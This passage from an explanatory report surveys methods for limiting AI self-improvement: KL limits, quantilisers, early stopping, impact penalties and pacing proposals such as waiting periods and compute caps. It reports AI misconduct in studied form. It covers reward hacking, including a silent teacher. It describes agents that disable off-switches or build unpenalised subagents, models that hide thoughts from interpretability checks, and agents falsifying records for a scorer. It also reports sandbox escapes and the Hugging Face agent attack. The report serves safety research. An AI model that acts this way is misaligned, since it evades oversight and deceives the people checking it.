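Suppose one answer exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores 10, all others score 0, and the base policy picks the exploit one time in a million. With β = 2, the trained model picks it about 0.015% of the time. This rises to 2.2% with β = 1 and 99.8% with β = 0.5. A developer who halved the penalty to get slightly better answers could therefore make a rare fault nearly constant.

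A limit on KL divergence also guarantees much less than a quantiliser at the same distance. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 is 6.9 nats from its base policy, and it causes the one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.1% of the time. Another policy that is also 6.9 nats away could cause it about 55% of the time. KL divergence is an average over everything the system does, so a system can use its whole allowance on one option. Even 1 nat leaves room for a probability of nearly 10%. (When the proxy has heavy-tailed errors, as Kwa and colleagues showed, a tiny divergence can allow an unlimited gain in score.)

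Both methods also need a safe base policy. Developers can't usually consult trusted people at every step, so they use a model that imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a system kept close to this model may still act differently from the people it is meant to imitate. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything people would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. Training on rewards can then make those actions more likely.

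The proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every possible program for predicting human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that maximise reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator must give the longer one some weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. A system can then wait for the event and switch to maximising reward, and its KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

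More data hardly helps. It rules out some triggering events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which reliably earned the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had started, the original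 model also assigned a high probability to more silence.

Ten nats corresponds to behaviour the original model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student with silence. The trained models had therefore probably moved further from real people than from the original model, which imitated people. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat version's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version's 85% of the time.

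A silent teacher is harmless, and nobody can run the ideal imitator in the proof. The experiment does show that a small divergence is enough for a model to switch to simple behaviour that people would not display. Longer conversations did not make the silence rarer, even though the same limit on total divergence then allowed less per word. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence rather than the average per word.

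Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Limiting how much total probability can move would instead make only the actions that maximise the proxy more likely, even with a perfectly trustworthy base policy. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every plausible model of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If three models put an action at 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, the imitator will never do anything those people would never do. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical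 version for a large model, and people might not have time to answer its questions during a rapid intelligence explosion.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

A developer can also end training early. Goldilocks' law implies that some light optimisation pressure helps, but it doesn't specify how much. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point from the geometry of the problem.

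A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid, and training moves the policy as far as possible in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward even though the proxy score still rises. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

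Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most θ. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain when moving straight along the proxy.

For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a step gains less than half as much proxy reward as a step straight along the proxy would. This happens once the path has turned more than 60° from the proxy. At 50°, the true goal is at most 50 + 30 = 80° from the path, so the true reward is still rising. At 70°, the true goal could be 100° from the path, so the true reward could be falling.

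Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated goals and proxies. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The early-stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. It loses reward because it stops as soon as further optimisation would lower the reward under any possible true goal, even if it would still raise the reward under nearly all the others.

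The rule also depends on θ, and if the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, the result can be as bad as training without a limit. Developers might estimate the angle by asking experts to judge a sample of the system's behaviour, but this only measures the angle for actions the system already takes. A system that invents new kinds of action adds new dimensions to the solid, and the old estimate doesn't cover them. This is Millidge's off-distribution problem again, so early stopping suits a system with a fixed set of actions much better than one that keeps improving.

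### Penalising impact

An impact penalty reduces a system's reward when the system changes the world too much. To calculate one, a developer has to measure change without listing everything people care about. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) does this with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each possible action, the system estimates how well it could still achieve each of these goals afterwards. Changes in either direction count, so the measure covers both breaking a vase, which lowers the system's prospects for every goal that involves the vase, and taking control of a factory, which raises them for many goals.

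Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in either direction. For an action a in situation s, the system receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, nothing).

R is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is the best score the system could still expect on auxiliary goal i, "nothing" means not acting, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The sums cover all the auxiliary goals.

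For example, suppose a robot could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it would change the scores to 10, 4 and 7. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.3 of the total of 30 for doing nothing. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2, subtracted from a reward of 1. Walking round the crate might change the scores by only 1 in total, for a penalty of about 0.02, so the robot walks round unless that route is much slower.

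Turner and colleagues' penalised agent passed all five small grid-world tests. In three of them it went round a crate, avoided a person and left its off-switch alone, and an ordinary agent failed all three. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, which supports the idea that preserving options for arbitrary goals often preserves them for the right one. A version penalised only for losing options disabled its off-switch, because staying on improved its prospects.

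The result depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which the system compares its action.

| Baseline | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent prevents changes that would have happened anyway, such as a pallet moving past |
| The world if the agent had never acted | After rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and collecting the reward, the agent puts it back to be destroyed |
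| Doing nothing at this one step | The agent can disable its off-switch early at little cost |

The failure in the last row comes from timing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent values each future step at 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If shutdown is two steps away, an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1 instead of 250. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing predicted futures up to nine steps ahead. For a system whose effects take years to appear, this fix would require predictions years ahead.

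The strength of the penalty, λ, is just as hard to choose. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and received the full penalty of λ. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. With λ too low, the side effects returned. A developer could start with a high λ and lower it until the system does something useful, but this is safe only if useful behaviour appears before catastrophic behaviour. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the choice of baseline, measure of change and strength as practical difficulties, and also identifies more fundamental problems that existing methods don't address. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ automatically after good and bad outcomes. This can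 control how often mistakes happen, but the adjustment comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

### Millidge's three penalties

Millidge's penalties on self-modification, hardware changes and resource gathering also cover actions with a large impact and thoughts about self-modification. He suggested using all three, since each would multiply the protection. If three independent penalties each failed one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a system that recognised when it was in training could appear to accept all three and later ignore them.

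Penalising attempts at self-modification is much like penalising other unwanted behaviour, which developers have done with some success. Penalising thoughts about self-modification is riskier, because the developer can only penalise what an interpretability tool detects. Suppose a tool catches 95% of these thoughts. Training against it could remove them, or it could teach the model to think them in ways the tool misses. Detections would fall to zero in both cases, so they wouldn't show which had happened. The Hugging Face agents falsified records that they expected a scorer to read, so current systems can already hide from a check they expect.

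A developer could keep a second tool out of training and use it only to check the model. This works until someone trains the model on what the tool finds. On balance, it seems better to penalise the model's attempts at misbehaviour but not its thoughts about it, so that researchers can still use those thoughts as a warning.

The hardware penalty is easier to define, and developers can reinforce it by denying a system access to the controls of its own machines. But the self-improvement loop may not need new hardware, as Forethought's simulation with fixed computing power suggests.

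Millidge accepted that penalising impact would make a system less useful, because nearly everything people want done has some impact. But he thought useful work had far less impact than turning the reachable universe into paperclips, so developers could set the penalty between the two and relax it gradually as they became more confident in alignment. An impact penalty is a reasonable way to prevent a single dramatic act, but AI research is harder to catch because it consists of many small steps. A better training method might be a few hundred lines of code, and writing them barely changes what the system itself could achieve. The impact comes months later, when people use the code to train a more capable model.

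Even if these proxies need to hold only before an intelligence explosion, as Millidge argues, a widely used system acts so often that rare failures can be frequent. If a penalty fails once in a million tasks and copies of the system do ten million tasks a day, the penalty fails about ten times a day.

Most of those failures would probably be harmless. An early failure would not immediately become an explosion, which is the strongest point in Millidge's favour. Training a better frontier model takes a great deal of computing power and often months of work, so people would have a chance to notice and intervene. But restraint learned in training is incomplete even in familiar situations, as the sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 showed. Millidge's penalties could make a runaway less likely, but people would still need to watch for failures and be able to stop the system.

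Millidge also expected the penalties on self-modification and hardware to barely limit what a system could do for its users, since few useful tasks require a system to rewrite itself. That was plausible in 2022, but leading developers now use their models heavily for AI research, and a model that avoided the whole subject couldn't debug a training run. A narrower penalty, covering only changes to the model's own parameters, would keep the model useful but still let it help develop its successor.

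### Successors without the limit

A limit on how hard a system optimises need not apply to what it builds. MIRI describes this problem for a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above some threshold. Building a maximiser is an excellent way to get such a result, so a satisficer might build one. A quantiliser could avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base policy. At an AI company, however, building powerful optimisers is ordinary work, so a quantiliser that imitated the company's engineers would build them too, even at q = 1.

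Impact penalties leave a different gap. The post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a grid world in which a robot earns reward for reaching a blue button and pays a penalty if an action changes how easily it could reach a red one. The robot can also assemble a second robot from parts. It escapes the penalty like this:

1. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then act freely.
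2. It switches the second robot on. Its own route to the red button is as short as before, so it pays no penalty.
3. From then on it does nothing. If the baseline is doing nothing at each step, this costs nothing, while the second robot pursues the reward without restriction.

Looking further ahead may not help. If the comparison assumes that the first robot will follow a certain policy, the second robot can be programmed to preserve the first robot's options only while the first robot follows that policy. Comparing with a world in which the first robot never acted is stricter, but it still leaves the second robot freer than its builder, because the second robot can gain the power to affect the auxiliary goals as long as it doesn't use that power.

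The penalty's underlying weakness is that it measures what the original system could do in future, so the system can give up some of its own options while something else gains them. These are toy examples, and a large set of auxiliary goals would make an unpenalised successor harder to design, but a more capable system would also be better at designing one.

A successor might even arise by accident. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a rich enough space of solutions can produce an optimiser whose goal differs from that of the search. A penalty on deliberate self-modification might not apply to this case.

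Limiting each successor may not limit the whole chain. Suppose each generation of models starts by imitating the last, and its developers then apply a quantiliser with q = 0.1. Each generation can be ten times as likely as the previous one to cause a particular disaster. After six generations the factor can reach a million, so a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance at the start is no longer guaranteed to be unlikely. The drift that KL limits allow can also accumulate if developers measure each model's distance only from its predecessor. They could use the original base policy as the reference for every generation, but that would also rule out much of the progress they wanted from new models.

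### When developers run the loop

Millidge's penalties target a system that tries to improve itself, but companies currently start each round of improvement and supply the chips. Their AI agents don't have to modify themselves, change their own hardware or gather resources, so all three penalties could work perfectly while each model helps build a more capable one.

Extending the aversion to all research on more capable AI would add little, because a developer who wanted to stop that research could stop assigning it, and one who wanted to continue would train the aversion away. The other limits also depend on what the developer wants. Developers choose q, β, θ and λ, and a company that is behind its competitors has a reason to loosen them.

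These methods could still make each round safer for a developer who uses them. An AI system doing research under a well-chosen limit might be less likely to seize computing power or plant hidden goals in the next model. But the people running the company would decide how soon that model starts work on its own successor.

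## Waiting periods, pauses and speed limits on AI-run research

A waiting period is a required delay before anyone may use a new model in research on more capable models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a US law imposing a longer one on every leading developer.

Companies and governments have other brakes available. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input to research or make developers use the inputs less efficiently. The inputs are computing power, for training and for experiments, and the labour of people and AI systems. The main proposals act on different parts of the loop:

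| Control | What it acts on | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A new model's work as a researcher | Continue research with older models |
| Delayed training run | The date the next model arrives | Run experiments and improve existing models |
| Cap on capability gained per period | The size of each improvement | Make gains that the chosen measure misses |
| Pause on specific workloads | Automated research on identified computers | Run other jobs, or move the work elsewhere |
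| Delayed public release | Customers' access | Use the model internally to build the next one |
| General pause | All research on more capable AI | Use and study existing models |

### A delay before each model starts work

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

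The proposed law would set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The delay would also give people time to study each model before it helps build another. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's own 14-day rule is an experiment, and the company may lengthen it.

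Solomonoff's example, in which the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, shows what such a rule could do. Suppose that each doubling is one generation and that every generation must take at least 60 days. The first four doublings take longer than that, so the rule changes nothing for three and three-quarter years. The fifth doubling would have taken about 46 days and now takes 60, so it still finishes before the end of year 4. After that, there are about six doublings a year.

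| Minimum time per generation | Doublings in the first four years | Doublings in year five | Gain in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinitely many | – | – |
| 14 days | 7 | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 5 | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 5 | 4 | 16-fold |

Any of these minimums removes the infinity, but 14 days would still permit growth that no group of people could supervise.

The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that nothing improves while a model waits. In practice the older models would carry on with the research. A developer who releases improvements continuously would simply have AI researchers that are always W days out of date. If software doubles every D days, those researchers are weaker than the newest ones by a factor of 2^(W/D), and research slows by the same factor. Writing D₀ for the doubling time without the rule, this gives

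D = D₀ × 2^(W/D).

The formula assumes that AI systems do all the research, that twice the AI labour produces twice the progress, and that r, the returns to research effort, is exactly 1. Solving it for three speeds of the loop gives these doubling times:

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 days (the recent pace) | 144 days | 172 days | 188 days |
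| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 1 day | 5.6 days | 15 days | 21 days |

The comparison with a control rod fits because the rule slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time by about a quarter at the recent pace, but makes it 15 times as long in a loop that would otherwise double every day. Even so, that loop would double about four times while each model waited. If r is above 1, each doubling would also take less time than the last, despite the rule.

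### Ways around the wait

A waiting period limits how often a more capable model can join the research, but not how much more capable each new model is. Six generations a year that each double capability give a 64-fold gain, while six that each quadruple it give a 4,096-fold gain. Developers would therefore have a reason to save up improvements and take fewer, larger steps. This is a problem if alignment relies on proxies, because each new model would differ more from the last one that people had checked.

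The proposed law would also need to define "significantly greater" capabilities. If it counted only models that improved by at least 10% on some measure, eight successive improvements of 9% would nearly double capability without triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period instead of with its immediate predecessor. Better tools raise the same problem, since they can make a model a better researcher without changing the model itself.

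The exemption for safety work may be the hardest loophole to close. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it safer, but also makes it more useful for engineering. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to avoid it. They accept that it will sometimes count harmless work as capabilities research, which they consider much better than missing actual capabilities research. Larsen and Dean likewise count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

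Westover and Sheffield designed their definition for limits on computing power, so they treat activities that use little of it as negligible. That assumption suits a waiting period poorly, because a new model could spend an afternoon using almost no computing power and suggest a better training method worth months of experiments. A strict rule would therefore have to keep the model away from the people and agents who plan capabilities research, even while the model helped the safety teams.

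For now, Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to this, and compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions that coding agents sometimes ignore. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check some of these decisions. But Mowshowitz complains that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

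### Caps on the rate of progress

A government could instead limit how much capability may increase in a given time, an option that Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider. This would close the gap for large jumps, but it would require a measure of capability that all developers accept and cannot easily manipulate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%.

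The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists figures from OpenAI's tests on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been using to test its systems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

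Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises the three reasons given. Loss doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can shift the figure by changing the training mix or the test format. A cap on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

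The figures that oaoage reproduces support the first reason. They compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. A limit on how low loss could fall would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3.

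A limit based on loss is subject to Goodhart's law. Loss was a good proxy for capability while companies improved their models mainly through pretraining, but once a limit depends on it, every company has a reason to make progress in ways that leave loss unchanged. Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all three, but regulators would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

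Comparing companies is harder still because each one measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall. A cap on how much loss may fall each year might get around this, but nobody has shown what the number should be, and loss has no known lower limit against which to set one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also thinks people need a cap on the rate of progress to stay in control, but according to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak does not know a good way to choose or enforce it.

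Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing to pause specific workloads. Governments, AI companies and data-centre operators would agree in advance on how to stop jobs that run automated research without interrupting customer services or other computing. For this to work, an operator must know which of thousands of jobs are doing the research, and the agents must not be able to continue on other machines. The July attack on Hugging Face slowed when many of the agents' runs ended at once, which suggests that stopping jobs can work. Chan and colleagues would also keep some automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that the agents are less likely to have other machines to run on.

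### Noticing an explosion in time

Pausing a workload at the right moment requires evidence that the loop is accelerating. Chan and colleagues want companies to regularly report indicators of how much of the research AI systems do, such as their share of research contributions, and of how fast research is progressing, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls. Companies would also report how they decide to give their research agents more responsibility, who supervises the agents, and any incidents. Existing reporting laws mostly don't cover AI that a company uses only for its own research, or don't specify which indicators to report.

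The frequency of reports matters as much as their content. In the earlier example with r = 1.5 and a first doubling of 30 days, the first four doublings take 88 days. A company that reported every quarter could describe an ordinary situation in one report and a 16-fold improvement in the next. Companies would therefore have to report monthly or weekly, or automatically when an indicator crossed a set level.

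Independent confirmation takes longer. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and its margin of error was still too wide to tell whether the pace of progress had doubled, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. With that much uncertainty, a company could defend saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

The policy's other condition, that AI is a plausible cause, is also open to dispute. OpenAI's loss curve fell much faster in 2026, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. OpenAI may well be right, but its explanation also shows that a company can speed up sharply without agreeing that AI is responsible. A threshold based on pace alone would be easier to apply, but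 it would cause some false alarms when a company had simply bought more chips.

OpenAI's latest position also relies on thresholds, but they apply to how capable a system becomes, whereas Anthropic's applies to how fast it gets there. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that developers would need safeguards in place before their systems crossed each threshold. A capability limit would still apply if progress were slow, but it requires someone to measure abilities that people lack.

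Pachocki's account of mathematics suggests any such warning could come late. OpenAI had given its models open problems for over a year before one upgrade started a run of solutions. He thinks deep-learning research could follow the same pattern "as soon as 2027", because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. A modest rise in an indicator might be the last reading before a large jump, which is a reason to set the trigger well below the level people fear.

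### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies have already tried several of these measures voluntarily. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was slowing the development and release of new models. OpenAI later said that it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Business Standard linked that pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet.

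Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving a release protects customers, but it slows AI-run research only if the company also stops using the model for that work.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not far enough along by then. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one of them. Postponing internal use affects the loop of AI-run research most directly, because models do that research when the company uses them internally.

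Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the work is good enough. It also points out that the postponement already appeared as a risk to investors in the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing in October. That is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there could have legal consequences.

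The AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work, has estimated the delay's effect using a model of AI progress in which developers continue their research during the delay. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the model, postponing the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

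The figure can be so small because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and the later training run can use them. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in those six weeks. If that help would have sped up research by 6%, the loss is 42 days × 0.06, or about two and a half days. This calculation is only an illustration; the project itself simulates the whole course of AI progress. The loss would be much larger if each new model greatly sped up research, as it would late in an intelligence explosion.

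Amodei also acknowledges that the pause is partial, since smaller-scale research continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose a large part of its lead through a delay without greatly changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

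Lifland expects more from waiting periods, which keep every new model out of research for a time. The estimates use two milestones: an AI system that fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
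| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In both rows, the delay to full automation is roughly as long as the waiting period. If that pattern continued, postponing full automation by a year would require a waiting period of about a year.

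### Slowing down or stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) bases his case for slowing down on two events of summer 2026. The first was that AI progress became drastically faster, which he says was mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

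He still opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are very large, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be done safely, or how the company would find out if it were wrong. The second objection is more damaging, because Anthropic's promise to stop depends on evidence of danger, and tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

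In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only sensible response is to stop. Amodei's first essay seemed to him to propose slowing to 50, but after reading the second he revised the figure to 85. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, a 14-day wait for each delays that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström also rejects the idea that Anthropic should wait for its competitors to accept the longer periods. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

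Häggström's 84 days is three times the four weeks that Lifland's model gives for white-collar automation, although the two describe different endpoints. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during each wait, which he admits is generous to Anthropic, but he also admits that six generations may be too many. Both figures are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60- to 90-day law would provide less than half a year by Lifland's estimates, so the proposal falls short of its author's aim.

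Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as competition allowed. They think reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slower progress, whereas Amodei speaks of one or two. Much of the disagreement is about how much time is needed. Slowing down could be enough if alignment needs only a year or two of concentrated work, but if it needs a decade, a modest speed limit would mostly just delay the disaster.

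Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, opposes a pause because he fears that the world would stop and later resume from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development to how well institutions are coping, but says that no one has worked out what this means in practice. He expects policymakers to rush into a flawed version if nobody does so soon.

Others worry more about who would control the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker, he also fears that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Chan and colleagues favour preparing such controls, but also warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favoured.

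These objections apply more to some controls than to others. Officials who can block individual models have to make many judgements in private, and each one is an opportunity for favouritism. A fixed waiting period that applies to every company leaves them much less discretion, although Amodei's version restores some by letting an agency extend it. It is also an odd tool for protecting established companies, because it delays only models that advance the frontier and leaves followers free to catch up. Costly audits and risk reports would do more to keep newcomers out. (Competition from abroad is a separate worry, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown need not cost the country its lead.)

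### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. Today's models do show such behaviour, which researchers can study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind: running AI companies more carefully, improving alignment, learning to interpret models' internals, and testing for longer.

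Anthropic has begun some of this. Dozens of engineers who worked on capabilities have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These measures help protect against theft and escape, but they do less to show whether a model's goals will hold up once it is much more capable, which is the problem Millidge raised.

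The time between generations has to be long enough for researchers to find where the new model's behaviour departs from what people want, change its training, and check that the change worked. The automated researchers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues took up to 48 hours to develop fixes for known failures, so a 14-day wait allows about seven rounds. Failures that nobody has seen before take longer. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 44 days after the company shut the agents out. A 14-day wait would have ended a month before that account appeared, and a 60-day wait would have left about two weeks to act on it.

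A fixed period also ends whether or not the safety work is finished. Pachocki's proposal avoids this by making the next step depend on a milestone in monitoring. He doubts that safety research, even with AI's help, can keep up with pretraining at full speed. But it is hard to decide when a developer has met the condition. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power used for capabilities research, because an auditor can measure it without deciding whether a model is safe.

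## Compute caps, verification and international agreements

Auditors can measure computing power, but limiting it slows AI progress worldwide only if the limit covers every developer near the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but developers elsewhere remained unrestricted, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

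A company that pauses alone has even less time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that each week of delay lets rivals win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A pause will set a company back further as AI takes over research, because a rival whose models did all its research might make several months' progress in one month.

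The six-month estimate may be too pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. China would then need longer to catch up, but it could still continue alone afterwards.

### When nobody gains from racing

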